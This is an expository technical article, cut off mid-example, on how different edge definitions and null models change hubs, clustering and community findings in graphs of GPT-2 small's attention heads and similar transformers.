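# How the choice of edge definition changes the topology of transformer effective-connectivity graphs

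## Transformers as graphs and the statistics that describe them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers that have the same structure, each containing several parts. Researchers often represent a trained transformer as a graph in which the parts are nodes and an edge from one node to another means that the first influences the second. They can then use methods from network science to study which parts are hubs or whether the parts form tight clusters.

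To represent a trained model as a graph, researchers must choose an edge definition, which is a rule that assigns a number to a pair of parts. Some rules need only the model's weights, while others need text, a task, or an experiment on the running model. Each rule gives a different graph of the same model, so a statement such as "this model has a few dominant hubs" may reflect what the model learned, the choice of rule, or just the fact that transformers have layers.

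### The residual stream, heads and MLP blocks

The running example is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification.

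At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position. Each layer adds its outputs to the vector, so at any depth it equals the starting embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

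An attention head moves information between positions. Write $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$. The head computes

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O r_i .$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and for each $i$ the shares add up to one. They come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where the QK matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights. This matrix determines where the head attends, while the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it writes. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, and some edge definitions treat these three channels separately.

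After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them and acts on each position separately. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) points out that an MLP therefore cannot attend to earlier tokens, so any information it uses about them must come through an attention head.

All 12 heads in a layer read the same copy of the stream, and the model adds their outputs to it only afterwards. Within a single pass, a head in layer 5 therefore cannot affect another head in layer 5 or anything in earlier layers. Its output stays in the stream, so it can directly affect the layer 5 MLP, which runs after the heads, and every head in layers 6 to 11 (counting from 0).

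### Heads as nodes, tokens as nodes

There is no single correct graph of a model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that a graph could have a node for every addition and multiplication. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explicitly choose the level of detail, and they note that faithfulness to the computation does not determine the edges either. Many researchers connect heads in distant layers because the residual stream is a sum. If they allowed edges only between neighbouring layers, the graph of GPT-2 small would have 1,584 permitted pairs of heads and no triangles, so its clustering would be zero whatever the model had learned.

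In a head graph, each node is a model component, such as head 3 of layer 5, regardless of where in the text it acts. In a token graph, the nodes change with every prompt. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), for example, each node is one token position at one layer, and an edge runs from a token's state in one layer to a token's state in another. A hub in such a graph is a token at a particular layer, and its degree does not indicate whether any head is a hub.

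One can also combine the two by giving each component its own node at each position, but the graph then grows quickly. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, and over 25 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for decades and have terms for three kinds of connectivity. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, calls physical links such as synapses and fibre pathways structural (or anatomical) connectivity. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two units, whether or not they are physically linked. Effective connectivity is the directional effect of one unit on another, and one way to find it is to perturb the system and observe the response. Structural connectivity matrices are sparse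 and directed, functional ones are symmetric, and effective ones are full and non-symmetric.

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms "structural" and "functional" to connections between attention heads, deriving structural edges from weights and functional edges from correlated activity. The terms do not transfer perfectly, because most pairs of brain regions have no fibre between them, whereas the residual stream gives every earlier head a channel to every later one. A transformer's structural graph therefore becomes sparse only when a researcher applies a threshold.

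Strictly, an edge definition describes effective connectivity only if it involves changing the signal from one part of the model to another and measuring what happens. Path patching, which replaces the signal along one path with its value from another run, meets this standard, as does removing edges one at a time. Gradient methods estimate the result of such a replacement without making it, so they qualify only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

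Weight-based edges do not qualify as effective connectivity. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, describes them as channels that the weights permit, as opposed to the traffic on a given text. Similarity of activity does not qualify either, because two heads in the same layer may have correlated activity from reading the same residual stream, even though neither can affect the other. Attention weights are a harder case because they are part of the computation, but a head can attend strongly to a position whose value vector is close to zero, and that position then contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

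Even patched edges differ from effective connectivity in neuroscience, where an edge from A to B represents the effect of A on B. Patching usually measures the change in the model's final output, so the edge's weight is the effect of A on the answer by way of B, for one task and one choice of altered prompt. Li and colleagues leave effective connectivity to future work, so the 2026 terms "structural" and "functional" should not be applied to it.

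### The statistics, on a graph of five heads

In an example graph, heads A and B are in layer 0, C is in layer 1, D is in layer 2 and E is in layer 3. Some edge definition leaves five edges: A→C with weight 0.9, B→C with 0.4, A→D with 0.5, C→D with 0.7 and D→E with 0.6.

| Head | In-degree | Out-degree | Strength | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
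| C | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1/3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1/3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The definitions follow *Complex network measures of brain connectivity* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2010). Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if there is an edge from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of that edge.

**Degree and strength.** The out-degree of node $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}$, its in-degree is $\sum_j a_{ji}$, and its degree $k_i$ is the sum of the two. Its strength is the corresponding sum of weights, $s_i = \sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})$. The degree distribution is the list of all the degrees.

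A **hub** is a node in the top share of the graph by some measure of importance. *Rich-Club Organization Disturbances of the Individual Morphological Network in Subjective Cognitive Decline*, a brain-imaging study, defines hubs as the top 10% of regions by degree. The measure always needs to be named because different measures can pick out different hubs. In the little graph, C is the hub by total strength, but A is the hub by outgoing strength, with 1.4 against 0.7 for C.

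The **clustering coefficient** of a node is the share of its neighbour pairs that are joined by an edge. For a node $i$ with $k_i$ neighbours and $e_i$ edges among them, it is $C_i = 2e_i / (k_i(k_i-1))$. Nodes with fewer than two neighbours get zero. Node C has neighbours A, B and D, which make three pairs, and only A and D share an edge, so its coefficient is 1/3. The average over the graph is also 1/3.

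That formula ignores direction. Rubinov and Sporns also list a directed version, which allows for an edge in each direction between every pair of neighbours. In a graph that never has edges in both directions between two nodes, the directed value is exactly half the undirected one. The directed value for a transformer's head graph therefore cannot exceed 0.5, and comparing a directed figure with an undirected one introduces a twofold difference unrelated to the models.

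**Path length.** The distance $d_{ij}$ is the smallest number of edges on a route from $i$ to $j$. The characteristic path length is the average distance over all pairs, which is 1.6 here with directions ignored. Global efficiency is the average of $1/d_{ij}$, which is 0.73 here. Efficiency is safer for directed head graphs because no route leads from a later head back to an earlier one. The distance for such a pair is infinite, which makes the average distance infinite but adds zero to the efficiency.

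**Small-world index.** A small-world graph combines high clustering with short paths. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, measure this as

$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $C$ is average clustering, $E$ is global efficiency, and the subscript marks the average over randomized graphs in which every node keeps its degree. Values above 1 count as small-world. In the example the index is exactly 1. With directions ignored, the five degrees allow only one other arrangement, in which B and E trade partners, and it has the same triangle and the same distances. The triangle comes with the degrees.

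An index that multiplies clustering by efficiency, each relative to a random graph, can also be high when only one of them is. A graph with six times the random clustering and half the random efficiency still has an index of 3. Rubinov and Sporns warn that an earlier index of this type can indicate a small world in a graph that is merely clustered, and they recommend assessing the two parts separately.

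**Rich club.** Hubs form a rich club if they connect to one another more densely than chance predicts. *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* gives the coefficient as

$$\phi(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)},$$

with $N_{>k}$ the number of nodes of degree above $k$ and $E_{>k}$ the number of edges among them. In the example C and D have degree above 2 and share an edge, so $\phi(2) = 1$. That sounds impressive until one divides by the value in the randomized graphs, which is also 1.

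### What layer order fixes in GPT-2 small

The 12 layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each layer pair contains 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, which gives 9,504 permitted head pairs. Counting queries, keys and values separately triples this to 28,512. Adding the connections that involve the 12 MLPs, the embedding and the output brings the total to 32,491, consistent with Conmy and colleagues' round figure of 32,000.

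A head in layer $\ell$ can send to $12(11-\ell)$ heads and receive from $12\ell$. These numbers always sum to 132, so every head has the same total degree in the graph with every permitted edge. From the bottom layer to the top, out-degree falls from 132 to zero in steps of 12, while in-degree rises from zero to 132.

Clustering in this full graph is high. Each head has 132 neighbours, which form 8,646 pairs. The 726 pairs within a single layer cannot have an edge, and the other 7,920 all have one, so the clustering coefficient is 7,920/8,646, or about 0.92. This value does not depend on training, so a model with random weights would have the same one.

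Real studies keep only the strongest edges, but layer order still affects how many outgoing edges each head has. If one keeps a random tenth of the permitted pairs, a head in layer 0 has 13.2 outgoing edges on average, one in layer 10 has 1.2, and one in layer 11 has none. Early heads therefore look like broadcasters and late heads like receivers even when the edges are chosen at random.

The layer structure also distorts rich-club measurements. In the full graph, the top tenth of heads by out-degree consists of all 12 heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1. Heads in the same layer cannot be connected, so only 24 of the 91 pairs among these 14 hubs can have an edge. The density among the hubs is therefore only 0.26, compared with 0.92 for the whole graph.

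### Two nulls, and equal density

To separate what a model learned from what its architecture imposes, researchers compare its graph with randomized graphs. The method of randomization determines what the comparison can detect. The standard choice is a degree-preserving null, built by repeatedly picking two edges, such as P→Q and R→S, and swapping their targets to give P→S and R→Q, so that every node keeps the same number of edges.

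Shuffling edges while keeping each head's in-degree and out-degree often produces impossible edges in a transformer. In the five-head graph, swapping the ends of A→C and D→E creates D→C, an edge from layer 2 back to layer 1, which forms a loop with C→D. The layer counts of GPT-2 small imply that shuffling a sparse random sample of permitted pairs in this way, without regard to layers, makes roughly one edge in six impossible. About 11% of edges run backwards and 5% connect heads in the same layer.

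An architecture-preserving null model accepts an edge swap only if both new edges run from an earlier layer to a later one. It has its basis in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, in which Karrer and Newman (2009) build random graphs that preserve the order of the nodes and each node's in-degree and out-degree. They regard the order as more basic than the absence of loops, because the second follows from the first. In their graphs no two nodes share a position, but in a transformer layer with twelve heads, all twelve do, so a null model for transformers must also exclude edges within a layer.

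The choice of null model can change the conclusion. Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, randomized a cell lineage, a network of PhD students and advisors, and a citation network in four ways. The real networks generally came out less disordered than chance when the shuffling ignored the direction of links, but close to chance, with some deviations, when it kept direction. A stricter null also allows fewer rewirings. The five-head graph has none if layers and directions must be preserved, and a dense head graph has few.

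Clustering also depends on density. Keeping a random share $p$ of the permitted pairs in GPT-2 small gives a clustering of about $0.92p$, which is about 0.09 at 10% density and 0.27 at 30%. Two edge definitions whose cut-offs produce these densities would therefore differ threefold in clustering even if neither graph reflected anything the model had learned. Dividing by the clustering of a random graph of the same density only partly corrects for this, because clustering cannot exceed 1. The ratio can reach only about 2 at 50% density, compared with about 20 at 5%.

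Graphs should be compared at equal density, preferably over a range of densities, because thresholds are often arbitrary, as Rubinov and Sporns note. Density must also be calculated over the same set of possible edges. Huang and colleagues rank all unordered pairs of heads, including pairs in the same layer. In GPT-2 small that would be 10,296 pairs, so 10% density would mean 1,029 edges, compared with 950 if same-layer pairs were excluded.

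### The edge definitions side by side

The last choice before computing any statistics is how to handle the sign of an edge. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push the output away from the correct name. Replacing their signal strengthened the model's preference for that name. Most graph statistics can't handle negative edges, and Rubinov and Sporns recommend removing them before analysis. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) instead ranks edges by absolute score, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes rating a component by adding up its absolute edge scores. A strongly negative head can therefore vanish from the graph if negative edges are removed, but be a hub if absolute values are used.

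In the table, edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. EAP-IG is a variant that averages the gradient over points between the altered and the original input.

| Edge definition | Needs | Nodes | Direction | Sign | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | Weights only | Heads; also neurons and embeddings in Wang's map | Earlier to later layer | None (0 to 1) | Structural |
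| Attention rollout and attention flow | Text | Token positions at each layer | Earlier to later layer | Never negative | No clean match |
| Similarity of activity | Text, usually many samples | Heads | None | Signed for correlations; some measures are never negative | Functional |
| Path patching and edge removal | A task, with original and altered prompts | Heads, MLPs, embedding, output | Earlier to later part | Signed if the metric is | Effective |
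| EAP and EAP-IG | A task, with original and altered prompts, plus gradients | Heads, MLPs, embedding, output | Earlier to later part | Signed, often ranked by absolute value | Effective, by estimate |

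## Edges computed from the weights: composition scores

A composition score measures how closely the directions one attention head writes match the directions a later head reads. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to study a two-layer transformer with no MLP blocks. Researchers can use it to assign an edge weight to every permitted pair of heads without running the model.

### Three channels, three formulas

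Call the earlier head the writer ($w$) and the later head the reader ($r$). Write $M_r$ for the reader's QK matrix, and $N_w$ and $N_r$ for the two heads' OV matrices. The reader's attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ is then $x_i^\top M_r x_j$. Each stream vector $x_i$ is the sum of $a_i$, which the writer added, and $b_i$, which is everything else, so the score splits into four terms:

$$b_i^\top M_r b_j \;+\; b_i^\top M_r a_j \;+\; a_i^\top M_r b_j \;+\; a_i^\top M_r a_j$$

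The writer is absent from the first term. It enters through the reader's keys in the second (K-composition), through the queries in the third (Q-composition) and through both in the fourth. Since $a_i$ is $N_w$ times a weighted average of the stream vectors that the writer attends to, the second term depends on the product $M_r N_w$ and the third on $M_r^\top N_w$. The writer can also change the values that the reader moves, which is V-composition and depends on the product $N_r N_w$. Elhage and colleagues score the three channels as

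$$C_K = \frac{\|M_r N_w\|_F}{\|M_r\|_F \,\|N_w\|_F}, \qquad C_Q = \frac{\|M_r^\top N_w\|_F}{\|M_r\|_F \,\|N_w\|_F}, \qquad C_V = \frac{\|N_r N_w\|_F}{\|N_r\|_F \,\|N_w\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The fourth term of the expansion has no score of its own because Wang proves that its normalized size cannot exceed either $C_K$ or $C_Q$. In GPT-2 small, it is at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

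Small changes to these formulas can change which edges appear in the graph. The first published diagram of the two-layer model showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, which attends to the previous token. That result came from a bug. To save time, the code moved one of the four weight matrices from one end of the product to the other, which preserves the trace but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected graph is denser because two second-layer heads also compose with a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

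### A weighted average of squared cosines

All three scores have the form $C = \|RW\|_F / (\|R\|_F \|W\|_F)$, where $R$ is the reader's matrix and $W$ the writer's. To see what this measures, split each matrix into perpendicular directions, each with its own gain (its singular value). A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then, as Wang shows,

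$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

The shares on each side add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Suppose a reader and a writer each have two directions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for the reader and 0.8 and 0.2 for the writer. If the strong directions coincide and so do the weak ones, $C^2$ is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If each strong direction coincides with the other head's weak one, $C^2$ is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, even though both heads still use the same plane.

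A few high-gain directions can dominate the score. This is one of the objections that Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) raise in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, and it is why they propose an alternative that ignores gains. The effect is large for real head sizes. Two heads that share all 64 directions, with equal gain on each, get a $C$ of 0.125, because $C^2$ is 1/64. A score of 1 is possible only if each head has a single direction and the two coincide. A head can therefore have strong edges partly because its gain is concentrated in a few directions.

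The chance level of $C^2$ is $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, because each squared cosine averages $1/d$ when one head's directions are rotated at random. This holds whatever the gains are. In GPT-2 small, $1/d$ is 1/768, or about 0.0013, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues instead estimated the chance level from random matrices of the same shape and subtracted it from the scores.

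The gains do affect how widely $C^2$ varies around that average. By Wang's variance formula, a $C$ of 0.05 is about 45 standard deviations above chance for two heads with 64 equal gains each, but only 0.65 above chance for two heads with one direction each. Ranking edges by $C$ can therefore give a different graph from ranking them by distance from chance.

### How normalization changes the hubs

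Dividing by the norms removes the overall size of each head's weights from the edge weight. For example, if writer A has norm 10, writer B and the reader each have norm 1, and the normalized edge weights are 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B, then B has the stronger edge. Without normalization, the edge weights are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so A has the stronger edge. If each writer has these same edge weights to 20 such readers, the hub changes from B when outgoing strength is normalized (4 versus 1) to A when it is not (10 versus 4).

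Yamagiwa and colleagues find that in GPT-2 small the norms of QK matrices fall with depth while those of OV matrices rise. Unnormalized edge weights would therefore favour late heads as writers, early heads as readers in the Q and K channels, and late heads as readers in the V channel. Normalization doesn't fully remove the dependence on norms. Across the 9,504 head pairs, V-composition scores still tend to be lower where the denominator is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.386.

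Both versions have limits. The normalized score measures alignment, while the raw product measures how much signal would arrive if the writer's input were spread equally over all directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real activations are not spread this way. The model also rescales the residual stream before each read by a factor that depends on the text. Wang notes that this factor is the same for all edges into a given reader at a given position, so it can't change their ranking, but it makes connection strengths along a path of several heads uncertain.

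Another preprocessing choice is whether to multiply the rescaling step's learned weights, one for each coordinate of the stream, into the reading matrices before computing scores. Doing so leaves the model's output exactly the same. Wang does this, and Yamagiwa and colleagues report that such preprocessing substantially changes composition scores. Two studies that both use "the composition score" on GPT-2 small could therefore get different graphs.

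### Most pairs are far from chance

Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* is the most complete application of the score so far. It covers three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For each pair and channel, Wang compares $C^2$ with a rotation null, the distribution obtained by randomly rotating one side while keeping its gains fixed. Wang calls a pair "super-coupled" if its score is more than two standard deviations above chance and "avoidant" if it is more than two below. In an avoidant pair, the reader's directions are closer to perpendicular to the writer's than expected by chance.

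| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

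Training produces these departures from chance. In a randomly initialized GPT-2, about 2% of pairs in each channel are above the upper line and 2% are below the lower one. Pythia's training checkpoints show the order in which the structure appears. After 1,000 steps, 61% of K-composition pairs and 73% of Q-composition pairs in Pythia-160m are super-coupled, and almost none are avoidant. Avoidant pairs appear in these two channels between steps 1,000 and 4,000. In the V channel, the share of avoidant pairs rises from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end of training.

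This check shows that the scores aren't an artefact of head sizes or the formula. It doesn't establish anything about topology, because a random model has the same layer order as a trained one.

### From scores to edges

A graph with an edge for every super-coupled channel would be very dense. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the 28,512 candidates are super-coupled on average across the channels, which would give roughly 13,400 edges. Wang therefore selects edges with a second, empirical null, which compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind.

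The procedure has three steps. First, Wang sorts the candidates into 33 groups, one for each channel and each number of layers between writer and reader. Each candidate then gets a score for how far its $C$ lies above its group's median, in units of the group's spread:

$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Finally, a standard correction for multiple testing sets a cut-off in each channel so that the expected share of false discoveries is at most 5%. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 candidates (3.7%) pass.

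With the same weights and the same score, the two nulls give graphs of very different density. If two heads are linked whenever at least one channel between them qualifies, the empirical null links 717 of the 9,504 permitted pairs (7.5%). The rotation null would link at least 61%, since the Q channel alone reaches that figure. Even links chosen at random, with the same layer order and densities, would give a clustering coefficient of about 0.07 in the sparse graph and at least 0.56 in the dense one.

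The choice of spread estimate can also affect which edges are kept. Replacing the MAD with the interquartile range gives 987 edges, 986 of which are among the original 1,051. Using the mean and standard deviation instead removes 61% of the edges, because the strongest pairs inflate the standard deviation they are measured against. The same rule also produces different densities in different models. It keeps about 7.6% of candidates in Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, twice the share in GPT-2 small, so comparing clustering across these models would first require equalizing density.

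Because of the empirical null, an edge in Wang's graph is better read as a head pair that is unusual for its channel and distance than as a connected pair. The null treats the middle of each group's distribution as "no edge", which assumes that most pairs in the group are unconnected. That assumption is hard to accept literally, because most head pairs differ clearly from chance. If every head in one layer coupled strongly with every head in the next, few of those pairs would stand out in their group, and the graph might show hardly any of them.

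### The head graph of GPT-2 small

All 717 links lie in one connected component of 133 heads, so the remaining 11 heads have no links. The average degree is about 10.8 within the component and 10.0 over all 144 heads. Wang reports neither a degree distribution nor a clustering coefficient, so the paper doesn't establish whether the graph is a small world or has a few dominant hubs. Wang has released the map and the code, so others could compute both measures.

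In the paper's general description of hubs, heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly broadcast, meaning that many later heads read their output, while heads in the middle and late layers mostly receive. Layer order explains part of this pattern, since random links at the same density would give each layer 0 head about 10 outgoing edges and each layer 10 head about one. Without the actual out-degrees, we can't tell how much of the broadcasting comes from training.

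The long-range links are harder to explain this way, because Wang compares them with the number of permitted pairs at each distance. The median linked pair is five layers apart, compared with four for permitted pairs. In neighbouring layers, 6.4% of permitted pairs are linked. The share stays near 6% up to a distance of five layers, then rises to 11.5% at seven and 13.9% at ten.

Even so, the result depends on how one selects edges. Under the rotation null, Wang finds mostly short-range super-coupled pairs, in which heads in layers 2 to 6 write to the next one to three layers. There are some exceptions, such as strong coupling from layer 0 to layers 10 and 11. The empirical null compares each pair with others at the same distance, so it discounts coupling that is common among nearby heads. "Unusually strong pairs are more common at long range" is therefore a safer conclusion than "heads communicate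 mostly at long range". Yamagiwa and colleagues also see large scores between distant layers, for example from layer 1 to layer 11 in the V channel, but they treat this as a drawback of the score because it obscures the flow from layer to layer.

Wang then divides the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of link weight that falls within communities, minus the share expected if links were placed at random while each head kept its total link weight. A link's weight is the number of channels selected, from one to three. The algorithm finds five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers, with a modularity of 0.283. Ten runs with different random seeds gave similar partitions, with modularity between 0.264 and 0.285.

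A modularity of 0.283 is weak evidence of community structure by itself, because Louvain finds communities in random graphs too. A rough estimate for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 unweighted links is about 0.27. Li and colleagues run the right kind of check on their activity-based graph by shuffling its edges while preserving degree and then running Louvain again. Wang instead uses an ablation to argue for the communities.

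### What the ablation supports

One of the five communities has 30 heads, including all five of the model's main induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. To measure this ability, Wang gives the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and records how much better it predicts the second block than the first. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with constant averages removes 94.7% of that advantage. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removes a median of 1.9%.

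That comparison is easier to pass than it looks, because the five induction heads alone account for 60.8%. Ablating the other 25 heads and leaving those five intact is more informative. This removes 72.9%, against a median of 2.8% for matched random sets, so the community contains other heads that matter for copying, and the weights alone were enough to group them. The large effect appears only when the previous-token head 4.11 is ablated together with the other 24. Ablating 4.11 alone removes only 1.9%, even though it has the highest K-composition score of any writer into each of the five induction heads. Ablating the other 24 without it removes 13.5%, which is less than the 36.1% for the most damaging of their random control sets.

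Wang repeats the experiment in six models, with mixed results. The contrast is similarly clear in GPT-2 medium, where ablating the community removes 93.4% of the ability and ablating the controls removes 2.0%. In Pythia-2.8B the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched controls have to reuse many of the same heads, and ablating them removes 90.5%. Controls of equal size drawn only from outside the community remove 2.9%, but they don't match its distribution over layers. In GPT-Neo-125M even random sets remove most of the ability, which Wang treats as a caveat. The experiments are good evidence that one community in the smaller GPT-2 models has a real function. They do not test the other communities, or whether heads with high degree matter more than heads with low degree.

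### The channels disagree

Wang's graph merges the three channels, which affects the 326 of its 717 links that have more than one selected channel. Since the published totals also give 1,051 selected channels, 391 links must have one channel, 318 must have two and 8 must have all three.

| Rule for linking two heads | Links | Density |
|---|---|---|
| At least one channel | 717 | 7.5% |
| At least two channels | 326 | 3.4% |
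| All three channels | 8 | 0.08% |

The channels are not independent. If they were, at most about 38 pairs would have two or more channels. Still, requiring a second channel would remove more than half of the links, and requiring all three would leave almost no graph.

In all seven models, the V channel has more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones, whereas Q and K have more super-coupled pairs. Wang calls the cause of this excess an open question. Elhage and colleagues had already found little V-composition in their two-layer model, and removing its contribution had only a small effect on the model's predictions. The merged graph leaves out avoidant pairs because it selects only from the upper end of each group. Using the signed distance from chance as the edge weight would keep them, but most V-composition edges in GPT-2 small would then be negative, and most graph statistics can't handle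 negative weights.

It is also unclear whether the channels belong in one graph. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that Q- and K-composition affect how the later head calculates its attention, whereas V-composition affects only the information it transfers. Elhage and colleagues describe two V-composed heads as acting like a single "virtual" head. Paths of length two can therefore represent different processes. A path through two V edges represents information that the model moves twice, whereas a path through a K edge and then a V edge means that one head influences where a second head attends, and a third head then reads what the second one moved.

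### Possible channels and used channels

If composition scores reflect how a model works, they should be high for heads that are known to interact. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small with heads from the Mary-and-John task. These include "inhibition" heads, which stop a later head, 9.9, from copying the repeated name. The scores were noisy, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

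They solved this by dividing each head into its 64 directions and scoring each one. One direction in inhibition head 8.6 composes far more strongly with head 9.9 than the other 63 do, with a score about five standard deviations above the average. Removing the top-scoring direction from an inhibition head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%, although head 7.3 was an exception.

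Whole-head scores can miss this because $C^2$ for a head is the average of its directions' squared scores, weighted by gain. If one of 64 equally strong directions has a coupling of 0.32 and the rest are at chance, the whole-head score is only about 0.05, close to the chance level of 0.036. Scoring directions separately avoids this dilution, but the graph then has 9,216 nodes instead of 144, and any hubs are directions rather than heads.

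Merullo and colleagues found dominant directions for queries and values, but not for the key connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. Yet Wang's whole-head scores rank 4.11 first among the heads that write to 5.5 through K-composition. The two results are compatible if the connection is spread over many directions, because a whole-head score would then detect it better than a search for one dominant direction. Neither choice of node, whole head or single direction, seems to recover all the known connections.

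Even a perfectly measured alignment would show only that a channel exists. An induction head has little to copy in a text without repetition, but its edge from the previous-token head has the same weight for every text. Head-to-head scores also omit influence that passes through an MLP block. Wang's full map includes individual MLP neurons, which raises the number of candidate edges in GPT-2 small from 28,512 to about 633 million, but the graph with the five communities contains only heads.

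Any method that measures how a model uses its connections has to specify a task or a set of prompts. A graph based on the Mary-and-John task describes that task, and different prompts could give different hubs. Composition scores need no task, corpus or altered prompt, so the choice of text introduces no sampling error. They are also fast enough to compute for many models and training checkpoints. On a single consumer graphics card, Wang's code builds the full map of GPT-2 small in 15 seconds and that of Pythia-6.9B in 11 minutes.

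## Edges computed from attention patterns: rollout and flow

Unlike composition scores, attention weights change with the text, and one forward pass is enough to record them. In the usual token graph, the edge from position $j$ in one layer to position $i$ in the next has the attention weight $A_{ij}$. Each weight describes a single layer, and by the upper layers the vector at every position mixes information from many tokens. Strong attention to position 5 therefore need not mean that the model is using the input word at that position. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input tokens.

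### Proportions and capacities

Both methods start by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, which gives $\bar A$. They then add the identity matrix and rescale:

$$\hat A = \tfrac12 \bar A + \tfrac12 I .$$

The identity stands for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector upwards unchanged. The factor of one half makes each row sum to one again, but using it means assuming that attention and the residual connection matter equally in every layer.

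Attention rollout treats the weights as proportions. The weight of a path is the product of its edge weights, and the influence of an input token on a final position is the sum over all paths between them. Multiplying the layer matrices computes this sum, so the rollout for $L$ layers is $R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$.

Attention flow treats the attention weights as edge capacities. For each final position and input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that can pass between them without exceeding any edge's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge must share its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as proportional to $n^2$ for rollout and $n^4$ for flow, where $n$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens makes flow take 16 times as long.

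Suppose a two-layer causal model reads "The cat sat" and every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. In both layers,

$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of $\hat A^2$ gives the rollout weights for "sat":

- "The": $\tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac16 = \tfrac{23}{72} \approx 0.32$
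- "cat": $\tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac16 = \tfrac{17}{72} \approx 0.24$
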